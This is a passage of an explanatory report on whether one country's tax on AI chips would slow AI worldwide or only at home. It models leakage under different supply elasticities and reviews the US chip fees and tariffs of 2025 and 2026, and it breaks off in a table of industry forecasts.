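# Whether a chip tax imposed by one country slows AI worldwide or only in that country

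## What is a chip tax, and what would it mean for one to slow the AI frontier?

A chip tax is a charge on AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government collects it when a company makes, imports or sells the chips. The tax makes computing power more expensive, which might slow the development of the most advanced models because they take enormous amounts of computing power to build. No country has enacted a chip tax for that purpose. If only one country did, the chips its companies stopped buying could go to buyers abroad, and those companies could build their data centres abroad. How much the tax would still slow AI depends on who makes the chips, who else can buy them, which country leads in AI, and the stage at which the government collects the tax.

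### AI chips and how they reach a data centre

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts those numbers during training and later uses them to answer requests, a step called inference. Both steps consist of simple arithmetic repeated a vast number of times, and AI chips (also called accelerators) carry out many of these operations at once. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) puts AI chips' advantage over ordinary consumer processors at tens to thousands of times on AI work.

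Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the term to include chips and the data centres and electricity that keep them running, and cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A leading AI company splits its compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof estimates that training the final version of a model takes only perhaps a tenth of all research compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A chip tax raises the cost of all these uses alike, since nobody at the port can tell what a chip will be used for.

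*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as ingredients of AI. It points out that anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. This makes chips convenient to tax. But a chip tax does not stop researchers from improving algorithms, and a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same hardware.

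A chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A fabrication plant, usually one owned by Taiwan's TSMC, prints them onto silicon with lithography machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that the most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that advanced AI chips need. An assembly plant joins the processor and memory in one package, and a server maker mounts the packages in racks. The racks go into a data centre, whose owner may run its own models there or rent the machines by the hour to a company on another continent.

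### Where a government can collect the tax

The tax point is the stage at which a government collects a tax. AI chips could be taxed at manufacture, import, sale or use. For example, if a chip is made in Taiwan for a data centre in Texas, Taiwan could tax it when it leaves the factory. The United States could tax it at the port or when the designer sells it, or could charge the data centre's owner every year for running it.

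Where the tax is collected may matter little for that one chip, because the Texan buyer can end up paying it in any case, but it determines which other chips are taxed. A tax at the factory gate covers everything the factory makes, including chips bound for Frankfurt or Singapore, so it can raise prices for buyers everywhere. Buyers can avoid it only if a factory in another country makes comparable chips. A tax at the American port covers only chips entering the United States, and a company can avoid it by building its next data centre in Canada.

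Governments can also tax chip exports. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI*, by Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation, offers as a model the 15 per cent US fee on sales of certain AI chips to China. Such a fee raises chip prices for foreign buyers but not domestic ones, which is roughly the opposite of what a tax meant to slow domestic AI would need to do. The US chip tariff of January 2026 is not suited to that purpose either because, as Reason (2026) observes, it exempts nearly every domestic use.

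A government can also tax AI services instead of hardware. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter their services. The seller would collect it at the point of sale, so the tax would apply where people use AI, not where the model runs. If the US imposed the surcharge, an American customer using a model in a Canadian data centre would still pay it. This would make it harder for companies to avoid the tax by moving their machines, but it would affect the frontier only indirectly. A company sells no tokens from a new model while training it, so the tax would affect training only by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

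*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) bases its analysis of AI taxes on this difference between equipment and output. A tax on computing hardware, or on owning it, is a tax on a stock of capital, such as a data centre that will be used to produce other things for years. A tax on tokens or on the use of compute falls on a flow of services, and when the buyer is a final consumer it works much like a value-added tax. Korinek and Lockwood prefer the tax on services, with business users exempt, as long as humans remain the economy's main consumers. They rely on an old result in public finance, that a government does less harm to the economy if it raises money without taxing the tools of production. They warn that a compute tax would discourage investment in AI infrastructure, and would keep it mainly for a later economy in which autonomous AI systems own much of the capital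 and reinvest most of the output in themselves.

Korinek and Lockwood write about raising revenue and expressly set aside the use of taxes to steer behaviour. Their ranking reverses for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because a tax for that purpose is meant to discourage investment in AI infrastructure. They also remark that where a chip producer earns monopoly profits, beyond what it needs to stay in the business, a government can tax the excess without distorting anything. Such a tax would raise revenue but would not slow AI. If a chip tax came entirely out of the producer's profit margin, buyers would pay the same price as before and order the same number of chips.

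How quickly a chip tax takes effect also depends on what it taxes. A tax on imports or sales does not apply to chips already in data centres, so its effect on the total stock would build up over some years. An annual tax on owning or using chips would affect existing ones immediately, but only those the taxing country can reach.

### Who wants to tax compute, and why

Most people who have proposed taxing AI want money for the public or protection for workers. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, proposed a tax on computing power in March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, Yang argues that the largest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they absorb, and that the revenue from his tax should go straight to ordinary people. In the same account, Korinek says that half a year earlier the idea was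 heard "only in very select circles".

The economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson gives a different reason, which is to slow the replacement of workers. He has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a remark that adamnmichel quotes and disputes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. A country could slow automation at home with its own tax even if the world's best models kept improving as fast as before, since the jobs at stake depend on what its employers adopt. Representative Greg Casar makes a similar case in The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* for an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program".

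Legislators have considered several taxes on AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom, including token taxes and an excise on the energy that data centres use. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports on a bill that would use the proceeds to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The longest list is in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI*, published in October 2026, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It includes an "AI chip tariff or export fee" as option 12, next to a tax on computer equipment, and names data centre operators and chip importers and exporters as the payers. Its summary lists the purposes as revenue, fairness to the communities around data centres, fewer layoffs,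 less speculative investment and a check on corporate power. Of these, less speculative investment is the closest to slowing the frontier, but the two are only loosely related.

The tax literature mostly addresses dangerous AI indirectly. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, want the tax system to correct the imbalance between heavy investment in capabilities and meagre investment in safety, which need not slow AI development. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, do count "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the harms that AI companies impose on others. They give three purposes for an AI tax: to price a harm so that companies do less of it, to redistribute gains and losses, and to pay for regulators. These purposes can conflict, because if companies keep buying chips despite a tax, it raises more revenue but fails to slow them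 down.

People who mainly want to slow the frontier for safety have seldom chosen a tax on chips. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax the training of large models, explicitly to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence. The blogger felipecalerof would combine a hard cap on the compute that companies devote to AI research with a progressive tax below the cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options that would set rules on how companies use their compute and models or limit the risk they may run, but none is a tax. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said "we should stop building the chips".

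Sastry and colleagues come closer to a chip tax when they discuss a yearly quota on chip production. Unlike a quota, which fixes the number of chips and lets the price rise, a tax adds a fixed amount to the price without fixing the number of chips. A government that taxes chips can therefore predict the cost to industry better than the slowdown. Sastry and colleagues add that slowing down unilaterally "may be ineffective in a competitive environment". ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a tax would push investment and innovation abroad.

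### Three things that "slower" can mean

Claims about what a national chip tax would do often run together three separate outcomes.

- **Less compute in the taxing country.** Its data centres hold fewer AI chips than they would have held without the tax.
- **Less compute worldwide.** The total falls, after counting whatever extra chips other countries install.
- **A later frontier.** The frontier is the capability of the most advanced AI model anywhere in the world at a given time, and it moves later if a given capability first appears, in any country, after the date on which it would otherwise have appeared.

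The AI Futures Project uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" more loosely, to mean moderating when companies develop AI above some level of capability "within a given jurisdiction". Under this definition, the United States could pace its own frontier while the world's best model appeared without delay in another country.

Leakage is the share of the fall in the taxing country's compute that is offset by a rise elsewhere. Suppose the world's factories make 100 AI chips a year and cannot soon make more. Companies in country A buy 70 of them and companies in country B buy 30. A then taxes chip imports, its companies cut their orders to 60, and the factories sell the other ten chips in B. Country A now has less compute, the world has as much as before, and leakage is 100 per cent. If the laboratory about to train the world's best model is in A, it can rent those ten chips in B over the internet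 and finish on schedule. If the factories had instead responded by making six fewer chips, only four would have gone to B. Leakage would have been 40 per cent, and world compute would have fallen by six chips.

Even if a chip tax reduced the world's total compute, it would not necessarily slow the frontier. A leading lab with fewer chips could keep its research going at full strength by serving fewer customers. Or the leaders might pay the tax and keep buying chips, so that the drop in compute comes from smaller firms that cannot pay it and were never near the frontier.

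When the loss does reach frontier research, the natural measure is how many months late a capability milestone arrives, which is the measure Gan uses. In Gan's scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than on estimates from data, compute doubles every six months. At that rate, if a tax permanently left the leading laboratory with a fifth less compute than it would otherwise have had, the laboratory would reach any given amount of compute about two months late. If the cut were one half, the delay would be six months. These delays do not grow with time, because compute still doubles every six months from the lower base.

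Here felipecalerof distinguishes between shifting the curve of capabilities to the right and stretching it. A shift delays progress without changing its speed. Stretching the curve slows progress, which gives people more time at each level of capability. That matters if safety research goes best on models just short of the dangerous ones. A chip tax at a constant rate looks more like a shift. Its effect may be even weaker, since companies will pay more for chips as AI becomes more valuable, and a rate that reduces their purchases one year may have little effect three years later. Stretching the curve would take a rate that keeps rising. If the government then repealed the tax, companies would have better chips and algorithms than when it began, and progress could temporarily be faster than if there had been no tax.

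## When one country taxes chips, where do the chips go?

A standard model of supply and demand gives a formula for how leakage depends on whether factories cut production and on the taxing country's share of the market. In the earlier example of 100 chips, leakage was 100 per cent when the factories kept producing at the old rate and 40 per cent when they cut back.

### A market with two regions

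Country A taxes AI chips. Country B, which stands for the rest of the world, does not. Both buy from the same sellers, who receive the same price for a chip wherever it goes. Three numbers describe the market:

- **s** is A's share of all the AI chips that companies bought before the tax.
- **e** is the elasticity of demand. When the price that buyers pay rises by 1 per cent, they buy e per cent fewer chips. For simplicity, e is the same in both regions.
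- **n** is the elasticity of supply. When the price that sellers receive falls by 1 per cent, they make n per cent fewer chips. If n is zero, the factories make the same number whatever the price.

After the tax, companies in A order fewer chips, and sellers have to lower their price to find buyers for the rest. Suppose the price they receive falls by 1 per cent. Companies in B then buy e per cent more chips, which is (1 − s)e per cent of the world total because B's share of the market is 1 − s. The factories make n per cent fewer. The chips that A gave up must equal the sum of the two, n + (1 − s)e, and leakage is the part that went to B:

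leakage = (1 − s)e / (n + (1 − s)e)

The formula includes neither the tax rate nor A's elasticity of demand. If the two regions had different elasticities, the e in the formula would be B's. A higher tax makes A give up more chips, but the same fraction of them goes to B.

Finding out how many chips A gives up takes one more step. Economists usually write such a model in logarithms, so that the effects of several price changes simply add up. Let T be the logarithm of one plus the tax rate, which is 0.223 for a 25 per cent tax, and let P be the change in the logarithm of the sellers' price. Purchases in A change by −e(P + T), since buyers there pay the sellers' price plus the tax. Purchases in B change by −eP, and world output changes by nP. The market clears when the change in purchases, weighted by each region's share, equals the change in output:

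−s·e(P + T) − (1 − s)·eP = nP

The solution is P = −s·e·T / (n + e). Substituting it back gives the change in each region's purchases. Dividing B's weighted gain by A's weighted loss then gives the leakage formula again.

Now suppose that A has 72 per cent of the market, roughly the United States' share, that e is 1.3, and that the tax is 25 per cent.

| Supply elasticity n | Price sellers receive | Purchases in A | Purchases in B | World total | Leakage |
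|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16% | −8% | +21% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | −14% | −11% | +18% | −3% | 65% |
| 1 | −9% | −17% | +12% | −9% | 27% |

(These are changes in logarithms. An exact solution differs by two percentage points at most.)

The elasticities are illustrative. The demand figure of 1.3 comes from a study by Cette and colleagues of information and communications technology in general. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* cites that figure but uses 1.15, on the grounds that businesses react a little less to price than consumers do. Neither number comes from data on AI chips, but the choice between them hardly affects the results. With 1.15, leakage would be 62 per cent at n = 0.2 and 24 per cent at n = 1. The supply elasticities are round numbers that run from a completely rigid industry to a fairly responsive one, and leakage depends heavily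 on them.

ITIF expects a blanket 25 per cent tariff on semiconductors to cut American consumption of them by 26 per cent. It calculates this by multiplying the rise in the average tariff rate by 1.15, which amounts to assuming that foreign sellers would not lower their prices at all. In the two-region model, sellers hold their price only if n is extremely large, and leakage is then close to zero. If supply is rigid, the tariff would reduce American purchases by much less than ITIF expects, and most of the chips that Americans gave up would go abroad.

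Leakage is also higher when the taxing country buys a smaller share of the world's chips. If A bought only 5 per cent, leakage would be 86 per cent at n = 0.2 and 55 per cent at n = 1, because nearly all buyers would be outside the tax. Faivre and Cen recommend that governments coordinate AI taxes to reduce leakage, which in this model means raising s. A group of countries with 90 per cent of the market would reduce leakage to 39 per cent at n = 0.2 and 12 per cent at n = 1.

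### Why supply is rigid at first

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the supply chain for AI chips as "highly inelastic", and it still is at several stages. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity in its two most advanced manufacturing processes and in CoWoS, its method of packaging a processor together with memory. TSMC's chief executive had already called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Memory chips are also in short supply, according to ITIF. On its earnings call of 15 October 2026, TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for its customers' finances and access to electricity, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026 (박 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

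New capacity takes years to add. On the same call, TSMC announced one more 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which will start volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, Chinese transcript). For packaging, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for equipment alone at seven to nine months or more, and *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) says new plants need three years to reach full output. Meanwhile, prices rise. In October, TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase for its CoWoS packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

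Although the industry cannot quickly make more chips, it could respond to a tax by making fewer. It probably would not, because chips are so profitable. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's is higher still. In the table, the sellers' price falls by at most 16 per cent. That would still leave a large profit on each chip, so nobody would leave a production line idle because of it. Sellers might not need to cut the price even that far, since there are unfilled orders in other countries.

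The supply of AI chips is somewhat flexible, because plants can use wafers, the silicon discs on which they print chips, for other products. Smartphones brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, and many of their processors use the same advanced processes as AI chips. If AI chips became less profitable, TSMC could use some of their wafers for phone chips, and the world would have fewer AI chips even if the plants processed as many wafers as before. TSMC also told investors that it was converting older equipment to the 3-nanometre process and shifting capacity between processes, so it can change its mix of products faster than its total output. Packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory are harder to redirect, since AI chips are their main use.

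Over several years, supply responds mainly through investment. TSMC plans its plants from its own estimate of demand years ahead, and, according to the transcript 张 published, it sends staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centres. It will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. A lasting American tax would lower its estimate of demand, so TSMC would build less than it otherwise would, and the market would move from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. The shortage could delay this, because while TSMC has more orders than it can fill, a tax that only shortens the queue gives it little reason to cancel a plant.

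Long-term commitments slow the adjustment further. Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, its interim chief executive told investors on the call analysed in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia has to sell the chips made with the wafers, packaging and memory it has promised to buy, so if American companies order fewer, it has a strong reason to look abroad. The rows with an n of 0 and 0.2 are therefore more realistic for the first two or three years after a tax.

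The loss of compute is small compared with the industry's growth, even in the bottom row. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a 9 per cent loss delays the world by three to four weeks and a 3 per cent loss by about a week. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its 2028 fiscal year, according to Kerravala. If compute grew only that fast, the delay would be about two months for a 9 per cent loss and less than three weeks for a 3 per cent loss.

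### Who pays when the seller's margin is 75 per cent

In the two-region model, sellers bear a share s·e / (n + e) of the tax through the lower price they receive, and buyers bear the rest. With the numbers used above, the sellers' share is 72 per cent when supply is completely rigid (n = 0), 62 per cent at n = 0.2 and 41 per cent at n = 1.

Nvidia could afford to absorb the whole tax. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to produce. If country A introduced a 25 per cent tax and Nvidia cut its price there to $80, the buyer would still pay $100, of which $20 would go to the government. Nvidia would make about $55 on the chip instead of $75. The tax would then not slow companies in A or send any chips abroad.

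It is less clear whether Nvidia would choose to do this. If it can sell the same chip in B for $95, it gives up $15 on each chip it sells for $80 in A. It would do better to ship more chips to B until the price there fell to what it earned in A, which is how the market reaches the top row of the table. Nvidia would need another reason to absorb the whole tax, such as a shortage of data centres and electricity in B, or the fear that its largest American customers would switch to chips of their own design.

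In the model, sellers take the market price as given, but a dominant seller sets its own. Suppose Nvidia could make as many chips as it liked at $25 each and could charge A and B different prices. If demand in A had a constant elasticity, Nvidia would make the most profit by leaving its own price at $100. Buyers in A would then pay $125 including the tax and buy about a quarter fewer chips. If demand followed a straight line instead, Nvidia would cut its price so far that buyers paid only about $103 including the tax, and purchases would fall by 4 per cent. Before the tax, both cases have the same price, margin and elasticity (about 1.33), so a high margin is little guide to how much of a tax the seller will pass on. That depends on how many customers would stop buying at higher prices, and no one has yet charged prices high enough to show this.

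A fixed charge per chip would raise the buyer's price more than a percentage tax, because Nvidia can shrink a percentage tax by lowering its own price. In the straight-line case, a charge of $25 per chip would raise the buyer's price to $112.50, while a 25 per cent tax would raise it to $103. When the seller has margins like Nvidia's, a government that wants fewer chips in its data centres would do better to tax each chip, or each unit of computing power, than to take a percentage of the price.

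Nvidia might treat a tax the way it is treating its rising costs. It expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the current quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, and Shilov reports that higher costs have led it to revise its pricing for the 2028 fiscal year. If costs also explain the lower margin, Nvidia absorbs an increase for a few quarters and then changes its prices. A chip tax might therefore have little effect on orders in its first year.

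During a shortage, buyers may instead pay the tax and order as many chips as before. If a seller rations chips rather than raising the price enough to clear the queue, each customer gets fewer than it wants. A company willing to pay $130 for a chip will still take its full allotment at $125 with the tax. The company gains less from each purchase, but no chips move to B. The tax would free chips for B only if it were high enough to make some customers buy less than their allotment.

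Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, instead treats a compute tax as a tax on capital and argues that, where the supply of capital is elastic, its owners escape the tax and workers bear it through lower wages. The argument is sound for a market in which investors can easily put their money elsewhere, but the chip industry in 2026 is far from that. TSMC and Nvidia earn large profits on capacity that they cannot quickly expand and would not want to leave idle, so a tax can take part of those profits for some years before anyone builds less. Albrecht's account becomes more accurate as contracts run out and companies decide on the next round of plants.

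### Taxing the factory instead

The tax discussed so far applies to chips that enter A. A tax on manufacture also falls on buyers in B, and the only untaxed chips are those made in countries without the tax.

The formula for this kind of leakage is a mirror image of the first one. Let m be the share of the world's AI chips that A's factories make. If the price to buyers rises by 1 per cent, buyers everywhere want e per cent fewer chips, and the untaxed factories make n per cent more, which is (1 − m)n per cent of the world total. The share of A's lost production that other countries replace is

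(1 − m)n / (e + (1 − m)n)

If A makes 90 per cent of the chips (an illustrative figure) and e is still 1.3, other countries replace 7 per cent of A's lost production when n = 1 and less than 2 per cent when n = 0.2. When supply is rigid, leakage is high under a tax on imports, because the factories keep producing and other buyers take the chips, but low under a tax on manufacture, because the untaxed factories cannot make up the lost production.

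Low leakage does not guarantee a slowdown. A 25 per cent tax on every factory in the world would reduce output by 13 per cent at n = 1, by 4 per cent at n = 0.2, and by nothing if supply were completely rigid. A's tax on its own purchases cut the world total by 9 and 3 per cent in the first two cases. So in the short run, where the tax is levied greatly affects which country gets the chips but only slightly affects how many are made. Either way, the factories keep producing and the government collects part of the profit.

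The tax base is also smaller. TSMC charges Nvidia for manufacturing, and Nvidia's total cost, including memory and assembly, is only about a quarter of what the customer pays. A 25 per cent tax on what the manufacturers charge would therefore add at most about $6 to a chip that sells for $100. To collect $25 on that chip, a government would have to set the rate at 100 per cent or more, or charge a fixed sum per chip.

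### What the model leaves out

In the model, any buyer in B can take the chips that A gives up. Export controls, which forbid sales of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for them, prevent some of this. TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no data-centre computing revenue from China. If the strictest controls hold, the chips go to buyers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia, or to data centres that American companies run there. Excluding buyers who cannot legally purchase the chips makes B smaller and A's share of the remaining market larger, so leakage is lower than in the table. The chips that do leak also go to friendlier countries, which matters a good deal to people who oppose a tax because they think it would help China.

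In the model, companies in A can also cut their orders as soon as the tax begins. A company with a multi-year purchase contract cannot, and the contract may specify whether the buyer or the seller pays a new tax. Until such contracts expire, A's purchases fall by less than the table shows, and fewer chips are left over for B.

Amazon and Google design AI chips for their own use and pay other companies to make them. A percentage tax on imports would apply to what they pay the manufacturer, which doesn't include Nvidia's profit, so it would add far less to the cost of one of these chips than to the cost of an Nvidia chip. That would give American companies another reason to design their own. Such companies already compete with Nvidia for the same plants, and Chen reports that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design unit, has recently obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. Some of the capacity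 Nvidia lost because of a tax could go to these companies' chips for American data centres, in which case A's compute would fall by less than its purchases from Nvidia. A charge based on computing power instead of price would treat both kinds of chip alike.

Albrecht raises the possibility that chip production may also get cheaper as the industry gains experience, so that each buyer's orders eventually lower the price for the others, but suspects that Nvidia captures most of this benefit. If the effect is strong, a fall in A's orders would in time make chips more expensive in B too. B would then buy fewer chips, making leakage negative. The table's figures don't include this effect, which would contradict the usual assumption that one country's restraint must benefit the others.

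Finally, the formula counts chips, not what companies learn with them. Companies in B may make some of their progress by studying or copying the models that companies in A release. If so, a tax that delayed those models could slow progress in both A and B, even with leakage of 100 per cent.

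## What have the US chip levies of 2025 and 2026 shown?

The elasticities in the two-region model are guesses, because no government has yet taxed the AI chips its own companies buy and seen how they respond. The closest real cases are in the United States, which since August 2025 has charged for some chip sales to China, put a tariff on a few AI chip models, and considered a much wider tariff. American data centres have so far paid almost none of these charges.

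### A fee for permission to sell to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip well below the company's best, and of a comparable chip from its rival AMD. In July it announced that it would allow the sales, but it held back the export licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive agreed on 6 August that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. The Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. AMD accepted the same terms. One Wall Street research firm expected the arrangement to raise about $2 billion.

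The fee replaced a ban, so Chinese buyers could get more American chips with it than without it. Because the US allowed the sales and imposed the fee at the same time, the sales that followed cannot show how much the fee alone discouraged buyers. The Tax Policy Center instead compares the fee with an open market, and objects that it makes American chips more expensive in China and so encourages Chinese companies to develop their own. It also expects the fee to be hard to collect, since a producer could sell to a middleman elsewhere who resells to China. Exporters avoided the American tariffs of 2018 in a similar way, by sending Chinese goods through Vietnam.

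Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the United States received 25 per cent of the sales. This time the government could collect the money at its own border.

### How an import tariff reaches chips bound for China

On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent duty on certain AI chips from the next day (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

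The duty covers far fewer products than that title suggests. A chip is covered only if both its memory bandwidth and its "total processing performance" fall within one of two narrow bands. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. One band covers a total processing performance of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other covers 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, infers that the bands describe Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The duty also applies to servers that contain one of these chips, but not to slower or faster chips outside the bands. Nvidia's B200, which was already on the market when the tariff began,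 is too fast for either band.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could normally ship it to China without it entering the United States. But under a licensing rule that the Commerce Department issued alongside the tariff, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before the seller can get a licence for China. The chips therefore incur the duty when they enter the country, even though they then leave again. American customs law usually refunds duties on goods that the importer later exports (known as drawback), but the proclamation allows no such refund, and none of its exemptions covers chips that are only passing through. Reason therefore calls the measure an export tax in practice, and suggests that its purpose is to get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

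The licensing rule also puts American buyers first. According to White & Case, the Commerce Department will approve a sale only if the United States has enough of the chip and making it for China does not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. So while supply is tight, Chinese buyers have to wait behind American ones and then pay an extra 25 per cent.

Some chips bound for China may escape even this duty. Under a deal the Commerce Department announced the same week, Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion in the United States. While a company such as TSMC is building American plants, it can import 2.5 times their planned capacity duty-free. According to Reason, H200s destined for China could use part of this allowance.

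### The exemptions for American users

The proclamation lists seven exempt uses, all in the United States: data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add others. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, which suits the largest companies. Smaller buyers can use other exemptions, such as research and development, which is defined to include any systematic use of knowledge to produce useful services or methods. Importers have to claim an exemption, but White & Case note that the instructions do not specify how to prove that they qualify.

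Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid little or no tariff on them. A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion in six months, or 18 times what the Wall Street firm expected from the 15 per cent deal.

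Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centres, but the narrow bands must account for part of it. A server full of B200s falls outside the bands, so it would have entered free of the tariff even without the exemption. If the government repealed only the exemption, companies building with the newest chips would still pay nothing. To tax the American AI build-out, it would have to widen the bands as well.

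In the two-region model, the tariff taxes B and spares A, as the 15 per cent fee did before it. It therefore provides no evidence of how American AI companies would respond to a tax on their own chips. If the tax made foreign buyers give up chips, some of those chips would go to American data centres, which fits the proclamation's reference to using imported chips where they "accelerate AI innovation in the United States".

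There isn't much evidence about foreign buyers either, because the duty will affect few sales if Nvidia's forecast for China holds.

The tariff does give some practical experience of running a chip tax. Customs officers can tell chips apart by published specifications, which a tax based on computing power would require. They can also charge different rates for different declared uses, at least if importers are honest. But importers declare the kind of buyer or building, so the declaration doesn't show whether a chip bound for a large data centre will train a frontier model or answer customers' questions.

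### Wider tariffs under review

In January, Trump also set out a second phase. The Commerce Department wanted broader semiconductor tariffs at a "significant" rate after trade negotiations ended, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The department had to give him a report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, so that he could decide whether to change the existing tariff. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* reported in late August that the department had not published the report.

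By then, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* had relayed claims that a much wider second phase might drop the exemption for data centres. In The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a milder account on 2 September, describing a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and those that do not build there should expect tariffs. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* adds that a commitment to manufacture in the country would be enough to avoid them. The data-centre exemption was still under review in late October.

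The United States Trade Representative (USTR) has since drafted another set of tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it act against foreign practices that burden American commerce. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists draft ceilings that include 15 per cent for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, 18 per cent for Malaysia and Thailand, and 20 per cent for China.

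The draft for Taiwan again exempts AI hardware. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) and 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* both report that it excludes servers, processing units, network switches and chips. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers that arrive separately are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would therefore enter free of the new duty, while a company that assembled the same rack in Texas would pay it on the imported fans and power supplies.

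None of these duties is in force. Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, thought they might start in January, but USTR is taking written comments until 5 January 2027 and hearings do not begin until 25 January. Taiwan's rate could rise to 25 per cent under a fallback option. USTR has not yet made a finding on Mexico, which matters for data centres because Mexico supplies the US with servers worth nearly as much as those from Taiwan.

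### What a tariff on American data centres might do

The available figures are forecasts because there is no tariff on American data centres to observe. The most detailed comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include companies that would pay the tariff, as The Next Web points out. Its *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) examines a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers with no exemption for data centres. CCIA estimates that computing equipment makes up 78 per cent of data-centre spending and that the United States imports 80 per cent of that equipment. Multiplying these two shares by the tariff rate gives 15.6 per cent, which CCIA treats as a tax on building a data centre.

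It then expects companies to relocate, cancel or delay about 20 per cent of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030. Dividing 20 by 15.6 gives an elasticity of about 1.3. That happens to be the figure for demand in the two-region model, but CCIA did not estimate it from data. It divided the industry into three groups and assumed how much of its plans each would change:

| Who builds | Share of planned spending | Share of own plans affected | Contribution to the total | What happens to the affected plans |
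|---|---|---|---|---|
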